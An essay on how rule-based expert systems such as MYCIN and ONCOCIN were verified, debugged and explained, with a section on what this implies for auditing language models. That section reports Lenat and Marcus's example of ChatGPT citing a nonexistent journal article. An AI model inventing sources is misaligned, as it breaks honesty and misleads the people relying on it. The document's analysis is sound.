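# Verifying and maintaining hand-built expert systems, and what the record implies for auditing learned AI models

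## How hand-built systems store knowledge, and what it means to verify them

An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying knowledge that its builders took from human experts and wrote down. Such programs spread from the 1970s onward. MYCIN advised physicians on antibiotics for infections, and XCON worked out computer configurations for the manufacturer Digital. Their builders kept the knowledge base, which holds the facts and associations of the subject, separate from the inference engine, the program that applies them to a case.

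The separation let people who knew medicine but not programming examine and challenge individual pieces of medical knowledge. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an account from inside the project, reports that the two physicians who supplied the medical knowledge found rules easier to understand than the team's earlier network of linked facts, because they could follow and criticise the lines of reasoning. This does not establish whether errors in the rules were also easier to find and fix, a question that requires defining some terms first.

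### Rules, facts and the engine

A rule base is a knowledge base made of if-then rules. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives English versions of several MYCIN rules. One of them, paraphrased, is that if an organism has not yet been identified with certainty and is Gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and aerobic, then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae.

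The facts of a case sit in a separate store. Each one names an attribute, the object that has it, the value, and a number from −1 to 1 for how firmly the evidence confirms or rules out the fact. Suppose the laboratory has reported on one organism:

| Attribute | Object | Value | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram stain | Organism-1 | negative | 1.0 |
| Shape | Organism-1 | rod | 1.0 |
| Aerobicity | Organism-1 | aerobic | 1.0 |

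The inference engine compares the rule's conditions with the store. No entry gives the organism's identity, and the three entries match the other conditions, so the engine adds a fourth entry: family, Organism-1, Enterobacteriaceae, 0.8. All the knowledge about bacteria is in the rules rather than in the engine. MYCIN had 200 rules at first and almost 500 by 1978.

Most conclusions take more than one rule. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, use a toy example about a university:

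- If someone is a professor, that person has a PhD.
- If someone has a PhD, that person has a BSc.
- If someone has a BSc, that person is a graduate.

Forward chaining runs from facts to conclusions. When a user enters that Marvin is a professor, the engine applies the PhD rule and stores the result. That result satisfies the condition of the BSc rule, which the engine applies next. It continues until it has stored that Marvin is a graduate and no rule can add a new fact.

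Backward chaining starts from a question and works back to the facts needed to answer it. If a user asks whether Marvin is a graduate, the engine finds a rule that he is one if he has a BSc, another that he has a BSc if he has a PhD, and a third that he has a PhD if he is a professor. No rule establishes whether he is a professor, so the engine asks the user. Forward and backward chaining use the same logic, but the program behaves quite differently in each case. MYCIN mostly chained backward, which suits a consultation because the program has to choose which of many possible questions are worth a physician's time.

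The conditions of several rules often hold at once, so the engine needs a policy for choosing among them, known as conflict resolution. The choice hardly matters in the simplest systems. Stefik, Aikins and colleagues (1982) point out in *The Organization of Expert Systems* that the engine can apply the rules in any order if the data and the rules are wholly reliable and conclusions only accumulate, but they add that few real tasks are like that.

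A library might have two rules: a graduate may borrow ten books, and a graduate who owes a fine may borrow none. Both apply to a graduate with a fine. In *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, Davis and King list five policies that designers had proposed for choosing between conflicting rules. The engine can take the first matching rule in a fixed list, the most specific rule, or the rule that matches the highest-ranking fact. It can also follow a separate chart of which rule outranks which, or favour the most recently used rule or fact. The graduate may borrow nothing if the engine picks the most specific rule, but ten books if it follows a fixed list with the general rule first. MYCIN largely avoided the choice by running every rule that applied and pooling the evidence, which works for diagnosis but would not settle how many books the graduate may borrow.

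### What an ontology adds

An ontology is a formal catalogue of the concepts in a field and the relations between them, from which software can draw conclusions. Many ontologies in medicine use a description logic, a formal language designed for this purpose. *Using description logics to evaluate the consistency of drug-class membership relations* offers a small example, which comes down to three statements:

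- A penicillin antibacterial has penicillin as an ingredient.
- A penicillin antibacterial treats or prevents bacterial infection.
- An antiseptic treats or prevents bacterial infection.

A reasoner, the program that works out what follows from an ontology, then classifies penicillin antibacterials as antiseptics, although nobody wrote that down. This follows from the second and third statements, provided the third is a definition, so that anything that treats or prevents bacterial infection counts as an antiseptic.

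*Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (2019) sets out the exact meaning of "follows". An interpretation *I* assigns each concept *P* a set of things, written *P^I*. A model of the ontology is an interpretation that makes every statement in it true. Concept *P* falls under concept *Q* if *P^I* ⊆ *Q^I* in every model. A concept is unsatisfiable if its set is empty in every model, meaning that nothing could be an example of it. The ontology is inconsistent if it has no model.

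Under these definitions, there is no conflict resolution. Two correct reasoners must draw the same conclusions from the same ontology, so the order in which they work cannot cause unexpected results.

The conclusions can still be false. A pharmacist would object to the conclusion that penicillin antibacterials are antiseptics, since antiseptics go on skin and wounds while patients usually swallow penicillin or have it injected. If an editor therefore adds a fourth statement, that no penicillin antibacterial is an antiseptic, the set of penicillin antibacterials has to lie both inside and outside the set of antiseptics. It must therefore be empty, and the reasoner flags the concept as unsatisfiable. The editor still has to recognize that the definition of "antiseptic" was too loose.

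Real ontologies are far too big to check this way by eye. SNOMED CT, a terminology for health records, has over 300,000 concepts, according to *MATRIX*. People write some of the relationships between these concepts, and software derives others, as *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* explains. This lets a fracture of the humerus appear under both fractures and disorders of the upper arm, an example from *Terminology binding with SNOMED CT to bridge differences in information structures*.

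### Verification, validation and one bad rule

Verification means checking a system against stated requirements or formal properties such as consistency. Validation means checking that it does what its users need and that its knowledge is true of the world. Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's mnemonic that verification is "building the system right" and validation is "building the right system".

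Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh illustrate the difference with an imagined addition to the university rules: if a person is a teacher and has tenure, that person is a "profesor". The missing *s* is a fault, meaning a mistake in the knowledge base itself.

A user enters that Marvin is a tenured teacher and asks whether he is a graduate. The engine stores that he is a "profesor". No other rule has that word among its conditions, so the chain stops and the system never reaches the right answer. A wrong output caused by a fault is called a failure. If nobody enters a tenured teacher, the fault can stay in the rule base for years without causing a failure.

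The fault is also visible in the form of the rules, because no other rule uses this rule's conclusion and nobody has declared that conclusion a final answer. This kind of irregularity is called an anomaly. Finding it is the verification that takes the least work, because a program can do it by comparing lists of terms, without running a case or having any information about what professors are.

If the editor puts the *s* back, the rule base passes the check, but the rule is still wrong. Many American schoolteachers have tenure but are not professors, and the system will infer that every one of them has a PhD. No check on the form of the rules will find this error. Finding it is the job of validation, which requires either a person who knows about schools or a test case with a reference answer, an answer accepted as correct that the output can be compared with. *Expert system verification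 and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) traces the difficulty to the fact that an expert system is both a piece of software and a model of somebody's knowledge, so even flawless software can contain a wrong model. Preece adds that verification is essentially objective, whereas validation is partly a matter of judgment, because someone has to compare formal statements with informal ones.

So checking for anomalies can miss faults, and it can also flag rules that are not faults. Suppose a builder adds a shortcut to the university rules saying that every professor is a graduate. The shortcut is redundant because the other rules already imply it, but the builder might want it for speed. It does no harm until the university starts appointing professors without degrees and an editor deletes the PhD rule but forgets the shortcut. The system then still concludes that every professor is a graduate.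 Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, therefore describe anomalies as "symptoms of probable errors" and leave it to a person to decide what each one means.

They sort anomalies into four types:

- Redundancy: a rule makes no difference to what the system can conclude.
- Ambivalence: the rules can lead, from acceptable input, to conclusions that someone has declared incompatible, such as that a patient is male and pregnant.
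- Circularity: a conclusion depends on itself.
- Deficiency: some acceptable input leads to no conclusion at all.

Formal checks can depend heavily on what people have thought to write down. A program checking for ambivalence, for example, cannot flag a conflict between "male" and "pregnant" if nobody has declared them incompatible.

The time a check takes depends on how far it has to follow the rules. Looking for terms that lead nowhere takes time roughly proportional to the number of rules, while comparing every rule with every other takes time that grows with the square of that number. Contradictions that emerge only over several steps take the longest to find, because the checking program has to trace every possible chain. Preece and Shinghal put the number of paths at about *b^d*, where *b* is the average number of conditions in a rule and *d* the average number of rules in a chain.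 O'Keefe and O'Leary cite timings for one such program, KB-Reducer, which took 40 seconds of processor time to check 30 rules and 10 hours to check 370, or about 900 times as long for about 12 times as many rules. The timings come from 1980s hardware, but the way the time grows is a property of the problem.

### Readable, traceable, predictable

People who call a hand-built system transparent may mean any of three things, and a system can have one without the others.

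A rule is readable if a trained person can understand it by looking at it. Both library rules are readable, and so is the false rule about tenured teachers, since a schoolteacher could spot the mistake at once.

A conclusion is traceable if the system can show which steps led to it from the input. For example, the university system can list, in order, the rules it used to conclude that Marvin is a graduate. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and lay users are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. A trace also helps with repair, since it leads straight to the rule that wrongly gave the schoolteacher a PhD. It helps less with the misspelled "profesor", where the problem is a step the system never took.

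The system as a whole is predictable if a person who has studied the rules can tell what it will do with a new case. The library example fails this test because a reader of the two rules also needs to know the conflict-resolution policy to tell how many books the graduate with a fine may take. O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that if a developer misunderstands this policy, the system can behave unexpectedly even though its knowledge base passes the developer's checks.

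Davis and King go further, writing that the overall behaviour of a rule-based system "may not be at all evident from a simple review of its rules", even for very simple tasks. They compare a set of five rules for adding two single-digit numbers with an ordinary five-line procedure that does the same job in a plain loop. The rules can affect one another only through the shared store of facts, so they need extra symbols just to keep a rule from firing again at the wrong moment. Moving the fifth rule ahead of the first stops the system from adding at all.

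Addition is close to a worst case for a rule-based system, and Davis and King would agree. They thought rules were awkward for step-by-step procedures but well suited to fields like clinical medicine, which involve many separate situations. They also found backward chaining of the kind MYCIN used easier to follow than most alternatives. We can learn how predictable a large medical or industrial rule base was only from its record.

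The people who built, maintained and studied these systems disagreed about what this meant for finding and fixing errors. Some held that written-out knowledge is easier to check because both people and programs can inspect it. Others replied that the rules, though readable, did not show the reasoning behind them. A third view is that maintenance depends less on the form of the knowledge than on how people correct it. There is also disagreement over whether the record offers much evidence about learned models, such as large language models, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

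## The case that written-out knowledge is easier to check

Defenders of written-out knowledge claim that an expert who can read the rules can trace a wrong answer to its cause, and that a program can search the rules for mistakes before anyone runs a case. Researchers at Stanford built TEIRESIAS to help experts trace errors in MYCIN, and a rule checker to find mistakes in the rules of ONCOCIN, a cancer-treatment system.

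### Tracing a wrong diagnosis

Randall Davis's *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program he wrote in the mid-1970s so that a physician could correct MYCIN without a programmer's help. Davis also warned, with King, that the behaviour of a rule-based system may not be evident from its rules. An expert using TEIRESIAS waits for a wrong answer and works backward from it, so nobody has to predict that behaviour. The method assumes that the inference engine works properly and that the expert can grasp, after a brief explanation, what a rule is and how backward chaining uses it.

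The article prints a session from December 1975. MYCIN had concluded that a patient's infection probably came from *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* did not belong on the list and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus*, did. The session then went as follows:

1. TEIRESIAS displayed Rule 184, which had produced the wrong answer. If the organism's family is unknown and it is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), the rule gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas*.
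2. The expert accepted the rule but said that its first condition should have failed, because MYCIN should have worked out that the family was Enterobacteriaceae.
3. TEIRESIAS displayed the two rules that could have established that family and marked the condition on which each had failed. One applied only if the Gram stain was unknown, and the other only if the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The expert accepted both rules and agreed that neither fitted this patient.
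4. A rule was therefore missing, and the expert typed one in. If the patient has primary bacteremia (a bloodstream infection) and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae.
5. TEIRESIAS turned the two typed conditions into four, and the expert corrected them. It then compared the new rule with existing ones and displayed a message that rules mentioning the site and the infection usually also mention where the organism entered the body. The expert agreed to a third condition, that it had entered through the gastrointestinal tract.
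6. The expert typed a reason for the rule. TEIRESIAS required this because the project's experts had sometimes looked at an old rule in astonishment, unable to see why anyone had added it. The program then reran the case from the saved answers.

The new rule removed all three errors. Once MYCIN had identified the organism's family, Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule that depended on the family concluded *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

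Davis thought the program helped mainly by narrowing the question. An expert who is asked "What should I know about the patient?" has little to go on. In this session the expert had the facts of the case, the rules MYCIN had used, and a request for a rule that would conclude Enterobacteriaceae for this patient. A narrow question helps in a field like clinical medicine, where experts may be putting a piece of knowledge into words for the first time.

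The session is a demonstration under favourable conditions, though. Davis created the fault by deleting one existing rule and every reference to it, so it was certain that a single rule could repair it. He also seems to have played the physician himself, since the program addresses the expert as "Dr. Davis". He acknowledges that adding one rule at a time suits the later stages of construction, when a system lacks only a few rules, and works less well when whole areas of a subject are missing.

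The new rule may also be too narrow. TEIRESIAS chose the gastrointestinal tract for the third condition because that was the value in this patient's record, which guaranteed that the rule would apply to this patient. Davis notes that the right condition might be more general. Rerunning the case could not show whether it should be, because that tested the new rule only on the case that had prompted it. Davis says that he had considered the effect of a new rule on the rest of the knowledge base "only briefly".

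### Checking rules without running a case

TEIRESIAS can start only after someone recognizes that an answer is wrong. Davis added a feature to help find missing knowledge that no case had yet called for, by listing the subjects on which MYCIN had the fewest and weakest rules. But three or four rules may fully cover one subject while a hundred are too few for another, and he saw no easy way to tell from the rules alone what was missing.

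ONCOCIN's rules were easier to check. The system advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in chemotherapy trials, where written protocols set the doses and the reasons for changing them. Each dose depended on a few attributes, each with a few possible values, and the values were always known with certainty. A program could therefore list every combination of values and look up the rules' conclusion for each.

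In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described a program that checked an expert system's rules directly. They argued that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of faults. Checking the rules could also begin before the inference engine was finished, and it needed no patient data.

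The program first sorts the rules into sets that draw conclusions about the same thing in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. For each set, it collects the attributes that appear in the conditions and builds a table of all combinations of their values. It then fills in which rules apply to each combination and reports four kinds of problem:

- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
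- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other already covers every case that it covers.
- Missing rule: no rule applies to a combination.

Suppose a library's loan period depends on whether the borrower owes a fine (yes or no), who the borrower is (undergraduate, graduate or staff) and what kind of book it is (ordinary or short-loan). That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. The librarians have written six rules:

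1. Nobody who owes a fine may borrow anything.
2. A graduate may keep an ordinary book for eight weeks.
3. An undergraduate without a fine may keep an ordinary book for four weeks.
4. Anyone without a fine may keep a short-loan book for one day.
5. An undergraduate without a fine may keep a short-loan book for one day.
6. The same as rule 3, which a second librarian has entered again.

| Fine | Borrower | Book | Rules that apply | Problem |
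|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | undergraduate | ordinary | 1 | – |
| yes | undergraduate | short-loan | 1 | – |
| yes | graduate | ordinary | 1 and 2 | conflict |
| yes | graduate | short-loan | 1 | – |
| yes | staff | ordinary | 1 | – |
| yes | staff | short-loan | 1 | – |
| no | undergraduate | ordinary | 3 and 6 | redundancy |
| no | undergraduate | short-loan | 4 and 5 | subsumption |
| no | graduate | ordinary | 2 | – |
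| no | graduate | short-loan | 4 | – |
| no | staff | ordinary | none | missing rule |
| no | staff | short-loan | 4 | – |

Someone reading the six rules one at a time would probably accept all of them. The conflict appears only when a graduate with a fine asks for an ordinary book. The gap is even harder to see because none of the rules mentions staff. The checker can point to the gap, but a librarian has to decide how long staff may keep an ordinary book.

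Whether two rules conflict can also depend on how the engine applies them. ONCOCIN's builders could label a rule as a default, which the engine would try only after all the ordinary rules had failed. The checker did not report a conflict between a default and an ordinary rule, so the accuracy of its reports depended on its information about the engine's policy.

Suwa and colleagues print one of ONCOCIN's own tables, for the drug cytoxan, made after somebody had added one rule and deleted another. Three attributes with two values each gave eight combinations. All four combinations for patients whose blood counts were low enough to call for a smaller dose had a problem. Two had no rule, one had two duplicate rules, and one had a clinically important conflict, in which one rule reduced the dose because of the blood counts and the other did not.

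The checker also found missing rules that the oncologist had overlooked. It found conflicting and redundant rules too, generally because somebody had given a rule the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table. Once it proposed a rule for a combination that made no sense, and while discussing it the team realized that several yes-or-no attributes were really different values of a single attribute. The paper doesn't count these finds or compare the team with one that had no checker, so it is hard to say how many of the faults ordinary testing would have caught.

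Both the oncologists and the programmers found the tables much easier to interpret than rules read one by one. This supports the case for written-out knowledge, since a program can only build such tables from explicit rules. It also suggests that people needed to see the rules side by side, because reading each one separately was not enough.

The method also produces false alarms. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, the book version of the article, points out that a full table can include pregnant males and alcoholic infants, for whom nobody needs a rule. Of the three kinds of inconsistency, it considers only conflict certain to be a true error.

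At the aerospace company Lockheed, Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues extended these checks in a program called CHECK, which they describe in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (1987). CHECK compares the conditions of every pair of rules, then their conclusions, and then the conclusions of each rule with the conditions of the others. The last comparison shows which rules can feed into which, so the program can find loops and conclusions that nothing else uses, such as the misspelled "profesor". Nguyen and colleagues say they used CHECK on a wide variety of knowledge bases, but Preece and colleagues complain that the papers on it give no examples from real ones.

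Neither program looks for redundancy or conflict that arises over several steps. Both would miss the redundant shortcut in the university rules.

### The four anomalies, defined exactly

Preece and Shinghal wanted definitions that would cover chains of rules and would not depend on how any one program worked. Let *K* be a rule base and *r* one of its rules. An environment *E* is a set of facts that a user could enter without breaking any declared constraint, meaning a set of statements that cannot all be true. Write *K* ∪ *E* ⊢ *H* if conclusion *H* follows logically from the rules and those facts together. The four types of anomaly described earlier then have exact definitions:

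- Redundancy: rule *r* makes no difference if {*H* : *K* ∪ *E* ⊢ *H*} = {*H* : (*K* − {*r*}) ∪ *E* ⊢ *H*} for every *E*.
- Ambivalence: *K* leads to incompatible conclusions if there is an *E* and a declared constraint *C* such that *K* ∪ *E* ⊢ *L* for every statement *L* in *C*.
- Circularity: conclusion *H* depends on itself if a rule that concludes *H* cannot fire on some *E* but can fire on *E* ∪ {*H*}.
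- Deficiency: *K* leaves a gap if {*G* : *K* ∪ *E* ⊢ *G*} is empty for some *E*, where *G* stands for any final answer.

Ambivalence covers what Suwa and colleagues called conflict, and redundancy covers what they called subsumption. The new definitions also apply when a problem arises only from ten rules in combination.

A formal anomaly still needs interpretation. In *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece gives an example in which all teaching assistants are staff, enrolled teaching assistants are students, and someone has declared that nobody can be both staff and a student. The rules are ambivalent because they classify an enrolled teaching assistant as both. But the declaration may well be the mistake, since many universities employ their own students as teaching assistants.

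Circular rules can be just as harmless. One rule might conclude that anyone with a degree is a graduate, and another that any graduate has a degree. The pair is useful if users can enter either fact, but if each fact can come only from the other, neither rule will ever fire.

The definitions also apply only to rules without numerical measures of certainty, because they rely on logical consequence. MYCIN's rules have such measures, so the formal checks could not fully cover the system that the best-known tool for tracing errors served. Davis had run into the same difficulty. If one rule gives evidence of 0.3 for an organism and another gives evidence against it, both may be sound, and apart from obvious cases it is unclear what would count as an inconsistency. Redundancy does more harm in a system with certainty measures, because the engine counts the same evidence twice.

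### What the checks cost

The further a check has to follow the rules, the faster the work grows as rules are added. A scan for terms that lead nowhere goes through the rules once, but comparing every pair of *n* rules takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 rules and 124,750 for 500.

Under the full definitions, a program must trace every path through the rules, roughly *b^d* of them, where *b* is the number of conditions per rule and *d* is the number of rules in a chain. With three conditions per rule, chains of two rules give 9 paths and chains of ten give 59,049. To find redundancy and ambivalence, the program must then compare the results in pairs, and 59,049 results make about 1.7 billion pairs. A small rule base with long chains can therefore take longer to check than a large one with short chains.

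Looking for missing rules can be worse, because every new attribute multiplies the number of combinations to check. Preece and colleagues describe a rule base with only 144 rules but 49 attributes, each with three possible values. A single table of all the combinations would need 3^49 rows, or about 2.4 × 10^23. ONCOCIN's checker avoided tables of that size because the system's builders had already divided the rules into small contexts.

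COVER, the checker that Preece and colleagues wrote, generated only about 11,000 combinations for the same rule base. It combined only attributes that the rules already connected. It also tried small combinations first, so once it found a gap, it did not list the same gap again with more attributes added. However, COVER may miss a gap that involves two attributes the builders never connected, and one likely reason for a missing rule is that nobody thought of the connection.

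Checks for redundancy and ambivalence can also require a vast amount of computation in the worst case. KB-Reducer, the program used in the ten-hour run mentioned earlier, may have to consider 3^*n* combinations for *n* possible inputs, since each input can be true, false or absent. For 25 inputs, that is about 850 billion combinations. Preece reports that the program generated 35,000 in the ten-hour run. Preece gives the size of the rule base as 570 rules, while O'Keefe and O'Leary give it as 370.

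Allen Ginsberg, who wrote KB-Reducer, argued that the worst case would rarely occur. It would require people to write rules that distinguish every possible combination of inputs, and nobody had built a system that large by hand. Preece and Shinghal say long chains seem uncommon in practice, though they base this on five systems and on anecdote. If they are right, the computation needed for checking is inconvenient but not prohibitive, at least for rule bases of the size people were building in the 1980s.

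### What a clean check leaves open

The people who built these checkers accepted that a false rule can pass every check, as the rule about tenured teachers does. Preece writes that the programs have "no access to semantic knowledge about the real world". If somebody had typed 520 milligrams instead of 250 throughout ONCOCIN's cytoxan table, the error would have created no conflict or gap, but patients would have received about twice the intended dose.

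An anomaly can also lead an editor to make the wrong repair. In the library table, rule 5 adds nothing to rule 4, so an editor might delete rule 5. But perhaps whoever wrote rule 4 meant it to apply only to staff and left out the condition. Deleting rule 5 would then remove a correct rule and keep the faulty one. Preece and colleagues make the same point in symbols, that missing knowledge can cause redundancy.

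The argument for these checks is that if a program first removes the misspellings, duplicates and contradictions, experts can concentrate their test cases on whether the rules are true. When a test case fails, they can use a tool like TEIRESIAS to find the relevant rules. Each method catches errors that the other misses, and both depend on somebody having written the knowledge down.

The combination still relies on the expert's judgment of individual rules. At each step of the TEIRESIAS session, the expert had to say whether the rules on the screen were correct, and the answer determined where the search went next. Suppose the rule about infections caught in hospital had contained a mistaken condition and the expert had approved it anyway. TEIRESIAS would have gone on to request a new rule, which would have compensated for the faulty one. The case would have come out right on the rerun, with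 the faulty rule still in the knowledge base.

### The case against language models

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, apply the argument to large language models. Lenat founded Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge in formal logic. He and Marcus object that developers train language models to give answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct. They cite a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer. ChatGPT named a real journal and people who had published in it, but the article it cited did not exist.

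By contrast, Lenat and Marcus say, a system like Cyc can produce every step of the reasoning behind an answer and the source of each statement used. The first of their 16 requirements for trustworthy AI is that a user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" until the explanation reaches basic principles or facts that the system takes as given. TEIRESIAS let an expert do this with MYCIN's rules, and Lenat and Marcus add a source for every statement. Another requirement includes recognizing when one statement contradicts another or makes it redundant, as the anomaly checkers did.

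Some of the mistakes they list are typical of 2023 models, such as ChatGPT's failure to work out that Romeo dies during *Romeo and Juliet*. But the argument about sources does not depend on how often a model is wrong. If a model's explanation is not a record of how it reached its answer, an auditor has little to inspect, even if the model is nearly always right.

Lenat and Marcus acknowledge two difficulties with this argument. The first is that an inference engine runs much too slowly if its formal language can express anything people can say in English, although they say that Cyc has ways around this. They also accept that nearly all knowledge is true only by default. They note that even the rule that everyone has an older biological mother must have exceptions, because otherwise there would already have been infinitely many people.

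In a knowledge base full of such defaults, two statements can disagree without either being a mistake, so a contradiction is much weaker evidence of a fault than it was in ONCOCIN's dosage tables. Lenat and Marcus want the system to set out the arguments for and against each possible answer and, where it can, weigh them. An auditor can still trace the answer, but has to judge both the statements and how the system weighed the arguments. Lenat and Marcus expect any trustworthy general AI to combine this approach with language models.

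A broader group of more than 50 researchers took up the idea in 2025 at a workshop of the AAAI, a leading AI conference. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) call for a public body of curated knowledge that people can examine and verify. Contributors could write it as rules, ontologies, causal models or even unambiguous English, and each formal statement would come with its source and the context in which it holds. They think such knowledge works better than learning from data when the rules already exist or when accuracy and transparency matter most, as in calculating income tax.

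They want the resource to be open source, run by a nonprofit foundation and as easy to install as an ordinary software library. Cyc made only a small fraction of its knowledge openly available, which they believe kept a community from forming around it. Outsiders also need access to the statements in order to check them.

Chaudhri and colleagues list completeness, consistency and redundancy among the criteria for judging the quality of the most basic knowledge, much as Suwa and colleagues did in 1982. They add a practical test of whether using the knowledge improves a system's performance on a set of tasks. They also want benchmarks to cover both the answer and the reasoning steps and individual pieces of knowledge behind it.

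The largest change from the 1980s is who would write the knowledge. Chaudhri and colleagues expect language models to do much of the drafting, by picking out concepts in documents, translating sentences into formal statements and suggesting alternatives when a check fails. People would supply the initial knowledge and review what the models produce. An expert who typed a rule into MYCIN had thought about whether it was true, but a reviewer may be the first person to consider a statement that a model drafted. The plan therefore depends even more than the older systems did on people noticing false statements.

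## The case that readable rules left the reasoning hidden

An expert using TEIRESIAS needed some idea of why a rule was correct to approve or reject it, but MYCIN's rules did not include the reasons. William Clancey, a researcher on the MYCIN project, discovered how much was missing when he tried to teach medical students from the rules. He came to argue that a rule can be readable even though nobody has recorded most of what a person needs to judge it.

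### A tutor that rejected a good answer

Clancey's tutoring program, GUIDON, was running by early 1979. It combined MYCIN's medical rules with about 200 rules for teaching, such as when to ask the student for a hypothesis. The project looked straightforward because MYCIN gave good advice and could already explain its steps.

Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes the exchange that changed his mind. A student suggested that a 34-year-old patient's infection might be due to *Neisseria meningitidis*, a cause of bacterial meningitis, and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for that organism. Yet MYCIN had a rule that made *Neisseria* a candidate in patients between 15 and 55. MYCIN had not yet determined whether the rule's other conditions were met, so it had drawn no conclusion from the age.

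To recognize the student's answer as reasonable, GUIDON needed a record of which condition in the rule was the actual evidence. Another rule suggests a different bacterium if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition in that rule only stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, and is not evidence for the bacterium. The two age conditions look alike in the rule base, and only a reader who already knows some medicine can tell them apart.

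### What WHY and HOW could answer

MYCIN's users could type WHY in response to a question, and HOW to see where a conclusion came from. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) includes a consultation in which one question was whether the patient was a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The user typed WHY three times. The first reply was that the answer would help establish whether the patient was immunosuppressed, the second was that this would help establish whether the patient had received corticosteroids, and the third was that steroids mattered to Rule 543, which concerns the bacteria causing a case of meningitis.

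The user then answered no, and MYCIN inferred that the patient was not on steroids without asking. When the user later asked HOW it had reached that conclusion, MYCIN named the rule it had used and the question that had led to it. MYCIN did well here by the standard of traceability.

MYCIN answered every WHY with the rule that needed the fact it had asked for and the goal that rule served. It could not explain why steroids should point to one bacterium rather than another, or why it investigated one matter before the next. Davis, who wrote the explanation facility, had pointed out both gaps.

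### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules is that a patient under eight should not get the antibiotic tetracycline. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and turns the permanent teeth black, which people do not want, so the physician should choose another drug. The rule includes the age limit and the drug to avoid but leaves out the reasons that connect them.

The rule against giving children tetracycline leaves out, among other things, a social judgment that a physician may weigh differently in an emergency. Clancey notes that a physician can deliberately break the rule if tetracycline is the only drug that will save a child's life. Someone who has only the rule cannot tell whether it exists to prevent a fatal reaction.

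The age limit is hard to check for the same reason. Clancey gives it as eight in the 1983 article and seven in the 1986 one, and a reader can't tell from either version of the rule which is right. Someone who knew the rationale could look up when the permanent teeth finish forming.

When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, or gave reasons slowly and tentatively. They were not withholding anything. The steps between the child's age and the prescription are the same every time, so an experienced physician has no need to go through them. Paul Compton later built a maintenance method on a related claim, that experts justify their decisions instead of reporting how they reach them. It is also unclear where a rationale should stop, since explaining the tetracycline rule soon requires the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey answered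 that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches something familiar, such as the fact that black teeth are undesirable.

### Rule 543 and the order of its conditions

Rule 543 has four conditions:

1. The infection that requires therapy is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The infection is bacterial.
4. The patient is receiving corticosteroids.

If all four hold, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

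The order of the conditions does not affect the rule's logic, but it shapes the consultation. MYCIN takes the conditions in turn, and for each unsettled one it tries to answer a more general question. The first condition makes it try every rule about what infection the patient has, and the third makes it try every rule about the type of meningitis. If an editor moved the fourth condition to the top, MYCIN could start asking about steroids before it had any evidence of meningitis.

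The order is a diagnostic plan: find out whether there is an infection, narrow it to meningitis, then to bacterial meningitis, and only then consider particular bacteria. The rule about alcoholism begins with the same three conditions. But no rule states the plan, and the knowledge base does not even contain the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Clancey had to reconstruct the plan by drawing a tree of MYCIN's goals and listing the order in which the program settled them.

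The order of the rules themselves, by contrast, was arbitrary. MYCIN tried the rules on a given question in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It would ask about alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule, number 535, had been entered earlier. Nothing in the knowledge base showed which ordering was deliberate and which was accidental.

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three layers. Strategy is the plan that determines when to consider a rule. Structure is the set of categories the plan uses to find the rule. Support is the reason the rule is correct.

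| | Tetracycline rule | Rule 543 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | When choosing a drug, go through the reasons against it | Consider factors that widen the range of possible causes |
| Structure | Age is one of the patient factors that can rule out a drug | Steroids are one of the things that compromise a patient; the three bacteria are unusual causes of meningitis |
| Rule | Under eight: no tetracycline | Bacterial meningitis and steroids: suspect the three bacteria |
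| Support | The drug discolours growing teeth, and people mind | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause infection |

Some rules need little support. The rule that a male patient is not pregnant, for example, can be explained as a fact about the world. Hidden reasoning is mainly a problem in rules that rest on cause and effect.

### Weights that data cannot check

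All but about 60 of MYCIN's 500 rules had certainty factors, such as the 0.4 for *E. coli*. Only a few of these factors were something like probabilities, which hospital records could confirm or refute. For example, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the project's book, the weights that relate a patient's age to the cause of meningitis came from published studies of how often each disease occurs.

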